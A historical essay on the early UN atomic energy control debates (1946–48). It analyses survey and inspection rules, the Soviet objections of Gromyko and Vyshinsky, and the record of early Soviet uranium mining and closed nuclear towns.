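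Military reservations were "not exempt", a rule the delegates stated in their explanation and again in the specific proposals. Presumably they reasoned that if army land were off limits, a government could hide a mine by putting a fence and a sentry around it. The wartime American project had run its bomb laboratory and plutonium reactors on closed reservations, so the delegates knew the danger was real. Formally, the rule treated every country alike and would have opened American bases too. But for any general staff it was the most alarming item in the fourteen pages, since an inspector with a good reason to visit one valley might also see what the army kept there.

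### A suspected mine inside a closed military zone

Suppose a government that has joined the treaty closes 2,000 square kilometres of hills for army manoeuvres. Its reports to the agency list granite there, of a kind that can hold uranium, but no mines. In fact it is digging enough ore to start a graphite reactor. It wants 50 tonnes of uranium in a year from ore with a uranium content of 0.2 per cent. Ignoring losses, it must therefore dig

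50 ÷ 0.002 = 25,000 tonnes of ore,

or nearly 70 tonnes a day. If it sends the ore out for milling, some fourteen five-tonne lorries must leave the zone every day. If it builds a mill inside, only about a tonne of uranium a week leaves, which one lorry can carry. But nearly all the 25,000 tonnes then stays behind as crushed waste, enough to bury a hectare about a metre and a half deep.

The agency becomes suspicious when it notices that the rock is promising and that the army has bought mining machinery or a new power line. If the hills count as an area known to contain ore, the agency's aircraft already fly over them routinely. If not, the agency must wait for a spot survey or show grounds for a special one. In either case it notifies the government and deals with a liaison representative, which gives the army time to stop the lorries and cover the buildings with netting.

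The delegates of 1946 considered camouflage "not very effective" against aerial photography, although it made the purpose of a site hard to determine. By comparing aerial photographs from two dates, the agency might find a new road, a heap of pale rock and a long shed. The government might then explain that the army is tunnelling out an ammunition store, which is plausible and which no photograph could refute.

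A ground party working outside the fence can set up seismic instruments and test samples for radioactivity, such as sediment from a stream that drains the hills. It can also ask to inspect lorries leaving the zone, as the first report suggested for traffic to and from areas likely to contain uranium. If the instruments detect regular blasting, the source could be a mine or an ammunition tunnel. Radium in the stream points to uranium, but it can also come from granite.

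The agency now has a good case for entry. Under the first report, mining in an area likely to contain uranium justifies an inspection by itself, so the agency need only show that the work is a mine. The zone is a restricted place, so entry requires special consent or a warrant, but the government cannot use the zone's military status as a defence. It can still dispute which building the warrant covers, how many inspectors may come, and whether they may photograph the access road.

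**Entry.** If the inspectors get in, an hour underground with a Geiger counter would probably show whether the site is a uranium mine. A few weeks' delay matters less at a mine than at a bomb workshop, because tunnels and waste heaps cannot be moved. But the army could use the delay to remove the uranium, since ten tonnes of the metal takes up about half a cubic metre and could be driven away in a night. If the inspectors find uranium, they need no proof of what it was for, because unlicensed mining is itself the violation, and the agency reports it to the treaty's members and the Security Council. If they find an ammunition store, they owe the government an apology and perhaps damages, but they will still have learned what is stored there.

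If a government refuses entry, the agency cannot force its way past an army. It can hold a formal inquiry and report a violation, and other governments must then decide what the refusal means. The consultants had praised their plan for producing clear warnings, and the seizure of a mine would be one. A refusal of entry is a much less clear warning, because a government with a uranium mine and a government with a secret airfield have the same reason to keep inspectors out. If a closed society often refused entry for ordinary military reasons, its refusals would lose their value as warnings, and a society that was actually mining uranium could hide it behind the same kind of refusal.

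The case shows the 1947 rules working fairly well until inspectors needed to enter the site. A mine big enough to matter would be hard to conceal from aircraft and instruments, which supports the delegates' confidence. But the rules could not give an honest but secretive government an easy way to prove that it was not mining. Such a government could have offered samples of the waste rock or a visit along a screened route, which a liaison officer might have arranged, but these offers require both sides to want the doubt settled.

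### What a surveyor would see besides uranium

It seemed "inevitable" to the delegates of 1946 that any system good enough to find hidden atomic work would also bring "knowledge and inspection of activities unrelated to atomic energy". Their remedy was to restrain the agency from misusing or disclosing what it learned.

According to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, aerial photographs would reveal a plant's power and water supplies and the movement of raw materials in and products out. Repeated flights would show every new factory and every large extension to an old one. The delegates wanted these details to recognise a separation plant, but an air force planner choosing targets would want the same ones. A strip of photographs also takes in whatever lies along the flight path, such as railway junctions, airfields and barracks. Photographs of heavily industrial districts were harder to interpret,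 though the delegates still thought them a fairly reliable guide.

They thought ground parties would pick up less irrelevant information than aircraft. A geologist sees one valley at a time and has little reason to look at a tank factory two valleys away. But he talks to people and sees how they live and who is guarding whom. A government that feared foreign contact more than foreign photographs might have objected to him more than to an aircraft. Some of the secrets in Soviet uranium districts were about how people lived and were guarded.

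The periodic reports would have revealed a good deal before any aerial survey began. A list of the largest electricity users would have identified aluminium works and other heavy industry, much of it military. Open societies already published most of this information in trade directories, geological bulletins and newspapers. Under the same rule, therefore, the United States would mainly have had to organise what it had published, while the Soviet Union would have had to disclose what it had kept secret.

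The Soviet expert, Professor S. P. Alexandrov, made this objection while the chapter was still in draft. He said that the proposals on aerial and ground surveys largely concerned "economic and other spheres not related to atomic energy", and he declined to discuss those sections. He had a point, since the delegates themselves used the word "inevitable". But by declining, he gave up the chance to ask for tighter limits, such as a cap on the area photographed, Soviet crews on the aircraft, or a rule that film be developed and kept in the country. His colleague Professor D. V. Skobeltzyn also stayed out of the 1947 working groups. The restraints in the second report are therefore what the majority thought a reasonable government should accept, and were never negotiated with the Soviet government, whose acceptance mattered most.

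### Little inspection, but wide access at the start

The consultants had promised that the Authority would do no large-scale inspection except of raw materials. In one sense the Commission kept that promise, since monitoring ore well would make visits to most factories unnecessary. But searching for ore required access to land, which the Soviet Union kept closed to outsiders. The exception for raw materials was therefore the part of the plan that the Soviet government would find hardest to accept.

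The survey also came first. Surveyors can rule out an area only after they have looked at it or trusted somebody else's account of it, so access would be widest in the opening years, when governments would trust each other least and the American bombs would still be in place. Bush's earlier scheme had instead started with visits between scientists and added inspection in steps.

The size of the Soviet Union, about 22 million square kilometres, would have made the agency dependent on its host. At a scale of 1:20,000, common for mapping at the time, a nine-inch negative shows a square 4.6 kilometres across. With the usual overlaps of 60 per cent along the flight line and 30 per cent between lines, each picture adds about 6 square kilometres, so photographing the whole country once would take nearly four million pictures. No new agency could have taken and read that many in its first years,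 so it would have had to choose where to look, and Soviet geologists had the best maps for making that choice. The agency could start with a few districts if it trusted those maps, but would have to search much more widely if it suspected that Moscow had altered them.

Spot surveys were a sensible solution, but they work slowly. If the agency photographed a random tenth of the remaining territory each year, it would have about a 41 per cent chance of photographing a particular mine at least once in five years (1 − 0.9⁵). A fixed rotation would cover half the territory in that time, but the government would soon learn which areas were finished. Random flights might still deter a cautious government, since a mine that operates for many years could be photographed in any of them. The agency would need either many more flights or a good tip about where to send them to achieve the rapid detection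 that Baruch demanded.

Access might not have shrunk as hoped, either. The consultants assigned the Authority to find new ways to recover uranium and thorium from low-grade materials. Each success would turn more ordinary rock into ore and reopen areas that surveyors had ruled out. Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic, now produces more uranium than any other country, most of it by pumping solution through buried sands that a prospector looking for rich veins in 1946 could easily have passed over. The right of re-survey would have entitled the Authority's geologists to return to such deposits.

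## Soviet objections in the UN debates, and the replies

Andrei Vyshinsky gave the fullest Soviet case against the majority plan at the General Assembly in the autumn of 1948. He was a deputy foreign minister and had prosecuted Stalin's opponents in the Moscow trials of the 1930s. He stated his objections to international ownership on three grounds:

- **Legal:** the plan was designed "to deny the sovereignty of States".
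- **Economic:** the agency could easily paralyse the development of many countries.
- **Strategic:** the Soviet Union would have to disclose the situation of its heavy industry and armaments works. UN inspectors, and through them American staff officers, would get "a complete map of military objectives".

He added that the agency would be a trust run by the United States, which could always count on a majority of the votes.

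The strategic objection bears most directly on access, but Soviet delegates had said little about it in the main political debates. In a technical committee in 1946, Professor Alexandrov had complained about surveys. In the Security Council, Gromyko argued mainly about the ban on the bomb, the Council's authority, and foreign control of Soviet industry.

### The ban and the Security Council, February 1947

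Gromyko answered the Commission's first report at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) on 14 February. He complained mainly that the majority had put off a ban on atomic weapons until a complete control system was ready, and so had wasted eight months. He said an early ban would build confidence and make the rest easier. He cited the agreements against gas and bacteriological warfare as proof that civilised nations could outlaw a weapon.

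The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a weak precedent for Gromyko's draft convention. It prohibited the use of gas and germ weapons but allowed states to make and store them, and many parties, including the Soviet Union, reserved the right to retaliate in kind. A government that distrusted its neighbours could therefore sign and keep its own gas. Gromyko's draft would have required every state to destroy its atomic bombs within three months, so an honest party would have had none to retaliate with if another had cheated.

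Gromyko also objected that the plan broke the UN's own rules. In December 1946 the General Assembly had asked for a control system "within the framework of the Security Council", but the majority wanted one within the framework of the United Nations. He thought the change was deliberate, because an agency outside the Council would escape the Soviet veto. He added that punishing violators without the consent of all five permanent members would treat the great powers as likely cheats from the outset and spread suspicion among them.

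Two delegates replied at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Twelfth Meeting* (1947) on 25 February. Paul Hasluck of Australia pointed out that the Assembly had left the Commission free to propose one convention or several. The majority had recommended a ban inside a single treaty, he said, so the two sides differed only about the order of events. As for the lost eight months, he said that most of the Commission had rejected Gromyko's view at the start, and Gromyko could hardly blame them for not giving way since. Eduardo Zuleta Angel of Colombia argued that if an accused state or its protector could veto punishment, control would work only against the countries least likely to build atomic weapons.

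Hasluck's reading of the resolution was correct. Zuleta Angel's point was stronger, since the Soviet Union and Britain, the two countries closest to a bomb after the United States, both had vetoes. Gromyko's objection about suspicion also fails, because any system of inspection assumes that somebody might cheat. He proposed an inspection system himself four months later.

But Gromyko had already made some concession on access. He told the UN Security Council that the control body could take decisions on inspection by majority in appropriate cases, and that the Soviet Union had made this clear at the previous Assembly. The veto he defended was over punishment. Hasluck thought some Soviet amendments to the first report might be acceptable. Warren Austin, the American representative, went further and suggested that the Council could assume agreement on any recommendation to which nobody had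 objected. This was too hopeful, since Gromyko had said he would return to other parts of the report in detail.

### The Soviet plan of 11 June 1947

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko proposed a control system. His summary to the UN Security Council a year later, though partisan, sets out the main provisions. Nations would keep their mines and plants, and an international control commission would inspect them periodically. Its inspectors could enter any facility that mined, produced or stored atomic raw materials or fuel, check stocks, and study production methods as far as they needed to keep track of the material. The commission could also ask any government for data on its atomic plants, verify the answers, and carry out a special investigation if it had reason to suspect a violation.

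A year earlier Gromyko had offered a ban that each state would enforce through its own laws, but the new plan would have put foreign officials inside Soviet uranium mines. Judged by its text alone, the plan was the largest Soviet concession of the talks.

In February 1947 Gromyko had made a related proposal, that international inspection should cover all existing plants making nuclear fuel as soon as the treaty took effect. Some delegates wanted the control agency set up first, since it had to exist before it could inspect anything. Others wanted the sources of ore brought under control at the same time as the plants. Gromyko said that he had accepted both amendments, and that the Americans still refused to discuss the matter, saying that timing belonged to a later debate about stages.

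He concluded that the United States wanted to control only other countries' ore. In June 1948 he asked the Council, "Are raw materials more dangerous than, for example, the atomic bomb?" His conclusion misrepresented the American plan, under which the agency would eventually own or manage the plants as well. But he was right that the Americans wanted ore surveys to start early and had given no date for opening their own plants. Starting the surveys and opening the plants at the same time would still have met the consultants' requirement that control of raw materials come before further progress.

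The Americans probably had a security reason for delay. An inspector who understood an isotope separation plant would take home much of the knowledge needed to build one, and the United States meant to release that knowledge in stages. In 1947, therefore, both governments had places they did not want the other's nationals to enter, though the Soviet government was protecting much more than the few secret plants that concerned the Americans.

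The American delegation criticised the June plan for leaving out three powers the majority wanted the agency to have: owning the plants, managing them, and deciding whether a country could build one. Gromyko replied that nobody had objected to the substance of his proposals. In his view the Americans were complaining only that his plan was not theirs, and he had never meant to adapt it to theirs.

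This reply confuses necessary measures with sufficient ones. A delegate could agree that inspectors should check stocks and still think that this would not prevent a bomb. On 5 April 1948 the Commission's Working Committee resolved that the Soviet proposals did not ensure effective control. Gromyko complained that the committee had given no reasons, then listed three that he dismissed as incidental remarks. The majority thought that the ban mattered less than he claimed, that his inspections would not be effective, and that his plan did not protect adequately against clandestine activity.

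Vyshinsky accused the Americans of praising inspection as the best method of control until the Soviet Union proposed it, and then deciding that it was useless without ownership. Vannevar Bush's scheme of November 1945 had relied on inspection. But the consultants concluded in March 1946, fifteen months before the Soviet plan, that inspection alone was not a sufficient safeguard. The American argument for ownership was therefore older than the Soviet offer, and Vyshinsky's account was wrong.

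### What could happen between visits

The value of periodic inspection depends on the interval between visits, and Gromyko's summary gave none. Suppose a country declares a graphite reactor with a heat output of 100 megawatts, smaller than the first American production reactors. Such a reactor makes very roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, so in six months it makes

100 g × 180 days = 18 kg of plutonium.

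The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. If inspectors come twice a year, the operator could accumulate enough for three bombs between visits. He would still need several of those months to let the fuel cool and extract the plutonium in a chemical plant. The returning inspectors could probably prove the theft by comparing the reactor's heat records with the fuel on hand, but by then the government might be close to a weapon. Resident staff would notice within days that fuel had left.

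The majority was therefore right that occasional visits to dangerous plants were too weak, but this is a poor argument for ownership, because inspectors living at the reactor would give nearly as much warning as agency ownership would. The two sides could have bargained over the choice between a visit every six months and a permanent post. If the Soviet government was serious about inspection, it could have made concessions on this without transferring any plants to the agency.

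### Where suspicion would come from

Hidden sites were a harder problem. The majority criticised the Soviet plan for allowing special investigations only when somebody suspected a violation. Gromyko told the UN Security Council that this was the only correct approach, and asked whether anyone imagined such investigations as "a sort of gallivanting" about a foreign country without reason.

Gromyko had a good case on the right to enter buildings. Like the Soviet plan, the majority's own first report required demonstrable grounds for suspicion before the agency could enter most undeclared places. Both plans also let the control body question governments about their reports. They differed over how the control body would find grounds for suspicion. The majority's agency could photograph the ground, sample streams, visit tin and gold mines, and ask for reports on large users of electricity. In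 Gromyko's summary, the Soviet plan's commission inspected atomic facilities and checked what governments told it about them, but he listed no routine search for facilities that a government had left out.

Under the Soviet plan, no one would look for the previous section's secret mine in a closed military zone by comparing aerial photographs from year to year or sampling the stream. Inspectors at the declared mines would find the accounts in order, because the hidden ore had never entered them. A suspicion could still arise if a refugee described the mine or a foreign intelligence service passed on a report. The investigation might then work well, but it would depend on luck or on espionage, which the Soviet government was presumably trying to prevent.

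The majority's criticism is therefore sound. The Soviet plan offered a reasonable but thin check on declared plants and almost no protection against the secret activity that the majority feared most.

The offer could still have mattered a good deal if the commission had the right to decide what counted as suspicion. Gromyko had accepted majority decisions on inspection in appropriate cases. If a special investigation was such a case, a majority friendly to Washington could have voted to inspect any site in the Urals on the strength of an American intelligence report. If the suspected state had to agree that the suspicion was reasonable, the offer would have meant very little. Gromyko did not settle this in his June 1948 speech. It was the most useful question to ask him about access, because his answer would have shown whether the Soviet Union would admit inspectors to a site it had not declared.

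### Can sovereignty survive control?

Gromyko maintained that the June plan would give effective control without infringing the sovereignty of the states that joined it, and that the American plan was incompatible with sovereignty. The majority replied that no effective plan could leave sovereignty untouched. Hector McNeil of Britain told the Assembly in 1948 that if governments were going to shy at giving up some sovereign rights, "we might as well shut up shop". In its third report, the Commission's majority acknowledged that its plan would cut into the traditional rights of states but saw no alternative to sharing sovereignty in this field.

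The Soviet plan itself supports the majority on the general principle, because Gromyko had offered a treaty right of access to every uranium mine. If sovereignty means that foreigners may not enter or ask questions without permission each time, both plans infringe it. If it means the freedom to accept limits by treaty, neither does, since states would have joined either plan by choice. Under either meaning, foreign access alone cannot make the majority's plan a violation of sovereignty while the Soviet plan respects it.

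Gromyko had a better argument about the extent of the agency's powers. An inspector only observes what an owner does, but under the majority plan the agency could also refuse a country permission to build a reactor, or manage the reactor after it was built. The Soviet government said that it would never place its economy, or any branch of it, under foreign control. Gromyko added that other governments might see the matter differently, but that was their affair. The majority replied that all treaties limit sovereignty, but it still had to show why control required foreign ownership and licensing in particular, and its case for this was weaker for declared plants than for hidden ones.

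The Soviet government was evidently willing to accept some outside limits on its economy, however, provided that a majority could not change them later. In 1948 Vyshinsky proposed quotas for distributing raw materials and atomic fuel among countries, and a quota fixed by treaty would have restricted Soviet industry too.

### Development, quotas and the American majority

Gromyko described the proposed agency as an international trust in which American financial and industrial monopolies would give the orders. In the UN Security Council he called it an "obedient tool" of American industrialists and suggested that the plan lacked only a retired American general at its head. This was mostly propaganda. The American government, not private financiers, owned the country's bomb fuel under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and under the majority plan the agency would eventually have taken over the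 dangerous American plants as well.

The complaint about votes was much better founded. If the agency's governing body had had the same members as the Security Council of June 1948, the Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine would have held two of its eleven seats. The other nine states could have outvoted them under a simple majority (six votes), a two-thirds majority (eight votes) or even a rule requiring nine votes. The two could have blocked a decision only if it required ten votes, and that rule would have been close to the veto that the majority wanted to abolish.

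The other nine would not have agreed on everything, since Syria and Argentina, for example, had interests of their own. But Moscow had reason to expect to be outvoted on where to put a reactor or whether to license a Soviet plant. The General Assembly's 40–6 vote for the majority plan in 1948 would have reinforced that expectation.

McNeil and General McNaughton of Canada answered the economic objection by saying that the most advanced countries would contribute the most. Their reply did not address who would decide where the benefits went. A country could believe in the benefits of international development and still fear that the agency would send them elsewhere.

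Vyshinsky's quotas would have eased that fear. If the treaty fixed each country's share of ore and fuel, no later vote could reduce it. India and Brazil wanted similar assurances. The majority plan already mentioned quotas without figures, so the two sides had something to negotiate. Vyshinsky said solving this problem would offer a way out of the deadlock, and complained that the Commission had paid too little attention to it.

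Quotas could not replace surveys, though. Setting fair quotas required some knowledge of how much ore each country had, which was why Baruch wanted an early inventory. The agency also had to be able to check that no country was secretly exceeding its quota. Vyshinsky's proposal answered the economic objection to ownership reasonably well, but it brought the argument back to who would be allowed to search Soviet territory.

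### The map of military targets

The majority never had a good answer to Vyshinsky's strategic objection. Its own experts had admitted in 1946 that an effective search for hidden plants would inevitably reveal unrelated activities. The majority offered travel rules, notice, legal procedures and a duty on the staff not to disclose what they learned. These could limit deliberate abuse, but an American geologist who had seen an airfield would still know where it was, and there was no guarantee that nobody had copied a roll of film.

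Vyshinsky was wrong to treat UN inspectors as American staff officers, since the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from a government. He also exaggerated when he spoke of a complete map. The agency would have surveyed the most geologically promising areas first, and the Commission's experts thought photographs of crowded industrial districts hard to interpret. But even a few strips of film from the Urals would have been valuable to American target planners, who in the late 1940s depended heavily on captured German photographs that covered little of the Soviet Union east of the Volga.

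The United States would have lost much less from surveys than the Soviet Union, because most of what they would find on American territory was already in print. The majority repeatedly said that its rules applied equally to all, but equal rules did not remove this difference.

Neither Vyshinsky nor Gromyko acknowledged a limit to this objection. Under the June plan, international inspectors would have entered every uranium mine, reactor and separation plant that the Soviet government declared, and these would have been among the first targets in a war. If the secrecy of their locations justified refusing surveys, it should also have justified refusing the inspections that Gromyko had offered. The strategic argument therefore explains resistance to searches outside declared sites, where inspectors might have come across tank works and bomber bases, but not a refusal to let foreigners into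 atomic plants, which the Soviet Union claimed it was willing to do. Either the offer was more generous than its critics recognised, or the government did not expect to have to honour it.

### The third report and the deadlock

The majority explained the impasse in the Commission's third report of May 1948. It had been unable to get Soviet agreement even to the parts of control it considered technically essential, let alone to the wider cooperation its plan required. It concluded that atomic control depended on cooperation in broader fields of policy, which the Commission could not bring about. Britain, France and the United States proposed suspending the Commission's work and sending the question to the General Assembly.

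Gromyko told the UN Security Council that changing the forum would achieve nothing if the proposals stayed the same. He accused the United States of deliberately preventing atomic control so that it could go on making bombs and use them to put political pressure on other countries. As an example of the Americans avoiding a settlement, he said they had refused to agree to Soviet proposals on scientific research, although nobody objected to the substance. He concluded that the Americans feared a compromise more than anything.

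That example shows less than he claimed. The majority regarded its plan as a single system and may have thought that agreement on research would be worth little until the question of hidden plants was settled. Still, refusing to record small agreements does harm in a long negotiation, and here each side lost a chance to find out whether the other would keep a limited promise.

Gromyko was more persuasive about the science. American delegates often said that the scientific committee's 1946 report supported their plan. He correctly replied that the committee had found control feasible but had not compared the American and Soviet proposals, since it worked from hypothetical examples and had no concrete data on atomic production. He also said that the report supported the Soviet plan equally well, which was true but did not help decide between the plans. The majority could defend its demand for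 surveys by arguing that small mines and plants are hard to find. But the scientists had not settled how much risk a government should accept in exchange for less intrusion, and the phrase "technically essential" obscured that choice.

Gromyko was also right that the Americans had not settled when their plants would be inspected. They had not set a date for disposing of their bombs either. The majority mentioned only what the Soviet Union had refused, which made the deadlock look simpler than it was.

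### How far the Soviet position moved

Soviet delegates did change their proposals between 1946 and 1948, mostly on inspection and the order of events.

| Date | New Soviet position | What the Soviet Union still refused |
|---|---|---|
| June 1946 | A ban on atomic weapons, with national laws to punish violators | Any detailed control scheme before the ban |
| February 1947 | Immediate inspection of fuel plants; majority decisions on inspection in appropriate cases | Punishment without the consent of all five permanent members |
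| June 1947 | Periodic inspection of atomic mines and plants; special investigations on suspicion | International ownership, management and licensing |
| Autumn 1948 | A ban and a control system taking effect together; quotas for ore and fuel | International ownership; disclosure of heavy and armaments industry |

The last change removed one of the main obstacles of 1946. In June 1948 Gromyko still insisted on signing the ban first, but that autumn Vyshinsky said his government would agree to impose the ban and the controls simultaneously. In principle, the Americans no longer had to give up their bombs in return for a promise of later control. But although two treaties could be signed on the same day, an inspectorate would take years to recruit and train, and Vyshinsky did not say whether the Americans would have to give up their bombs before it was ready.

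The Soviet refusal of international ownership was much firmer, and it continued after the majority had allowed national mining under licence and Vyshinsky had dropped the demand for a prior ban. This fits the claim that ownership was a central obstacle. The evidence that surveys were one too is weaker. When Gromyko listed the differences between the two plans in June 1948, he named ownership, management and licensing, and mentioned searches only to ridicule unjustified ones. Judging by his speeches alone, the Soviet Union objected more to foreign management than to foreign geological surveys.

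### Why the speeches are weak evidence of motive

Delegates chose arguments to suit their audience. Complaints about sovereignty and economic domination appealed to governments in Asia and Latin America that had their own reasons to distrust a rich country's plan. A demand to ban the bomb appealed to the public almost everywhere. Gromyko accused the Americans of talking about control to mislead the public, and American officials suspected him of the same thing. Neither side's delegates could easily have admitted in public that their government preferred to have bombs.

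The Soviet concessions are also hard to interpret. When Gromyko submitted the June plan on his government's instructions, the majority was committed to ownership and would almost certainly reject anything less. The Soviet government could therefore offer inspection with little risk of having to allow it, and gain a reputation for flexibility. But a government that sincerely wanted a weaker form of control would have made the same offer in the same words.

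Vyshinsky's strategic objection deserves slightly more weight than the others because it reflected badly on him. Most of the delegates he was addressing came from countries with published maps and little to hide, and he was telling them that his country could not tolerate being surveyed. If he had wanted only applause, he would have kept to sovereignty and American monopolies. But secrecy was also a convenient reason to give if the real one was a bomb programme, since a government would want surveyors kept out whether it was building bombs or guarding its armaments factories.

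The majority could have learned more by testing the Soviet offer. It could have accepted periodic inspection as a first stage, proposed that inspectors live at the largest plants, and asked whether the control commission could order a special investigation over a government's objection. A refusal would have shown the limits of the Soviet plan much more clearly than more speeches. Instead, the Working Committee voted in April 1948 that the proposals were inadequate.

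## What a survey would have found: the record of Soviet uranium

In the first years after the war the Soviet Union had very little uranium, and most of it came from other countries. In *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*, Ichikawa (2021) uses published Soviet documents to put the 1946 supply at 100.8 tonnes, measured as metal, of which 62 tonnes came from foreign mines. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, had asked for 200 tonnes, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a larger one to make plutonium.

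### Mines inside the Soviet Union

A private company had mined radium in the Fergana valley of Central Asia from 1908, but the ore was poor. According to Mellor's *Soviet uranium boosters* (2021), Soviet scientists had only 1.5 tons of uranium by the end of 1940. In November 1942 Stalin's war cabinet ordered mining at Taboshar in Tajikistan. Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, writes that two years later the whole industry still employed only 500 people. Donkeys carried the ore over mountain paths, 75 to 100 kg at a time. Producing a tonne of concentrate took about 2,000 tonnes of ore, or at least 20,000 donkey loads.

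In December 1944 Stalin gave the mines to the NKVD, the security police under Lavrenty Beria, who also ran the labour camps. The following May the Central Asian mines and mills became a single enterprise, Combine No. 6.

| Source of ore | Year | Ore (tonnes) | Uranium obtained | Historian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Asia | 1945 | 10,000 | 7 tonnes of concentrate | Medvedev |
| Central Asia | 1946 | 18,000 | 7 tonnes of metal | Ichikawa |
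| Central Asia | 1947 | 176,000 | 66 tonnes of concentrate, or about 25 of metal | Medvedev |
| Central Asia | 1948 | not given | About twice the concentrate of 1947 | Medvedev |
| Ukraine and North Caucasus | 1946 | 13,500 | 13.4 tonnes | Ichikawa |
| Czechoslovakia | 1946 | not given | 14.5 tonnes | Ichikawa |
| Czechoslovakia | 1949 | not given | 84.1 tonnes | Ichikawa |

The figures are rough. For 1946 Medvedev has Combine No. 6 processing 35,000 tonnes of ore, nearly twice Ichikawa's figure, but Ichikawa's numbers fit together. The ore averaged 0.07 per cent uranium and the mills recovered about 56 per cent of it, so

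18,000 × 0.0007 × 0.56 ≈ 7 tonnes.

The Ukrainian figure looks too high. Ichikawa gives an average uranium content of 0.05 per cent for the Ukrainian mines, and 13,500 tonnes of such ore would hold only about 7 tonnes of uranium. Either the Caucasian ore was much richer or one of the numbers is wrong.

These mines would have been hard to hide because their ore was poor. In 1947 Combine No. 6 processed seven times as much ore as the hypothetical secret mine in the section on surveys but got half as much metal. Piled to the same depth as at the hypothetical mine, that year's waste would have covered about seven hectares, although it was spread among seven plants.

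In 1946 the Soviet government sent out 245 prospecting parties to look for better deposits, and by January 1947 geologists had raised the estimate of domestic uranium reserves to about 1,400 tonnes, probably measured as metal.

### Czechoslovakia, eastern Germany and Bulgaria

The richer ore was in countries the Red Army had occupied. The Soviet government took over Bulgaria's Bukhovo mine in January 1945. In August of that year Soviet troops occupied the mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. In November the two governments signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of Czechoslovak uranium. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, thinks the Soviet government may have copied this treaty from the secret Belgian agreement of 1944 on Congo ore. In 1947 the Soviet company Wismut received sole rights to uranium in Saxony and the neighbouring districts of eastern Germany.

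Jáchymov's ore averaged 0.14 per cent uranium and eastern Germany's 0.15 per cent, twice the grade of Central Asia's. Subtracting Czechoslovakia's 14.5 tonnes from Soviet imports in 1946 leaves about 47 tonnes, which must have come from Germany, Bulgaria and any smaller suppliers. Ichikawa reports later estimates of reserves of 1,600 tonnes in eastern Germany, 465 in Czechoslovakia and 90 in Bulgaria. He puts Czechoslovakia's total deliveries by the end of 1949 at 102 tonnes, which leaves only about 3 tonnes for 1947 and 1948 together. That is hard to believe, since the Jáchymov enterprise employed 7,966 people in 1948. Up to 1950, Soviet imports sometimes reached three or four times domestic production.

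In 1945 Soviet physicists also found 100 tonnes of crude uranium oxide in Germany, which the Germans had made from Congo ore seized in Belgium.

Colonel S. P. Alexandrov, a geologist who worked for Beria, helped arrange the Czech supply. In September 1945 he told Czechoslovak officials that it was not the Soviet Union that had declared the atomic bomb the weapon of the future. He was almost certainly the Professor Alexandrov who complained at the UN a year later that surveys would reveal matters unrelated to atomic energy. If so, he knew very well what the surveys would find.

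In January 1946 the Czechoslovak government learned how sensitive the subject of uranium was. Its foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, told the UN that he hoped no Czechoslovak uranium would be used for mass destruction. Reuters wrongly reported that he had proposed international inspection of uranium mines. The prime minister immediately cabled from Prague that the country must not be drawn into such discussions because of its secret obligations to the Soviet Union. Masaryk offered to resign.

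### Closed towns and prison labour

Prisoners worked at almost every stage of the Soviet programme. Medvedev counts 2,295 at Combine No. 6 in August 1945, chosen from the camps for their experience in mining or chemistry. By 1950, 7,210 of its 18,000 workers were prisoners, and several thousand deported Crimean Tatars and Moldavians worked alongside them. The Moldavians had the right to go home from 1948, but the authorities kept them at the mines for fear that they would talk. At Jáchymov, German prisoners of war made up nearly half the workforce in 1948, and Czechoslovak convicts began to arrive in 1949.

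Three closed towns turned the uranium into bombs:

- **Chelyabinsk-40**, near Kyshtym in the Urals, had the plutonium reactor and the chemical plant that extracted the plutonium. Some 45,000 prisoners and soldiers were building it in 1948.
- **Sverdlovsk-44**, also in the Urals, was to separate uranium-235. Its camp held 10,000 prisoners in 1949.
- **Arzamas-16**, around an old monastery at Sarov, designed and assembled the bombs. More than 10,000 prisoners were there by the end of 1947.

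Aircraft could have found Chelyabinsk-40 easily. The reactor was underground, but The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes a town ten kilometres west of the industrial zone and prison camps to the south-east. The chemical plant had a chimney 151 metres high, and its yellow smoke killed trees for many kilometres. Once the plant was running, a ground party could have found radioactive waste in the Techa river without approaching the fence. Arzamas-16 would have been harder to identify, but a camp of that size in a forest would have looked suspicious.

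The government tried hard to keep these places secret. Medvedev cites an order of December 1948 that sent 2,000 prisoners who had finished their work at Arzamas-16 to a special camp in Magadan, in the far north-east, instead of releasing them. Villagers on the Techa went on drinking the river's water for years, and the authorities moved about 8,000 of them only in 1955.

Western intelligence found some of the programme without surveys. The CIA's predecessors read letters from German scientists who had gone to work in the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, the uranium chemist Nikolaus Riehl wrote from Elektrostal, a small town east of Moscow, and analysts correctly inferred that a uranium plant was there or nearby. The plant made metal for the first reactors. In January 1946 a British consul visited Jáchymov and reported that the mines were in Russian hands, and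 a year later Washington knew about the secret treaty.

### The Combined Development Trust and Groves's forecast

The United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust in 1944 to buy up uranium ore. General Groves, who led the effort, wanted to supply the American bomb project and control the world market (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Combined Development Trust*, 2014). In December 1945 he reported that the countries in the Trust's group controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium (*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, 1945).

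Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports this as 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, but Groves's claim was narrower. He credited the Trust's group with only 35 per cent of the large low-grade deposits that might become usable in ten years or more if cost were ignored, and divided the rest between Russia and Argentina. He also said complete control of the world's uranium was impossible. He judged Russian ore far inferior and thought the Soviet Union probably could not use it unless it completely disregarded production costs.

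Groves repeatedly overestimated how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb, which they tested four years after Japan surrendered. In September 1945 he told the War Department that it would take them seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives five to twenty years, depending on effort. In November he told the Senate fifteen to twenty years, "more likely the latter", if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. In June 1948, according to War on the Rocks, he wrote that the Soviets could not have built a bomb in under a decade even if the Americans had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

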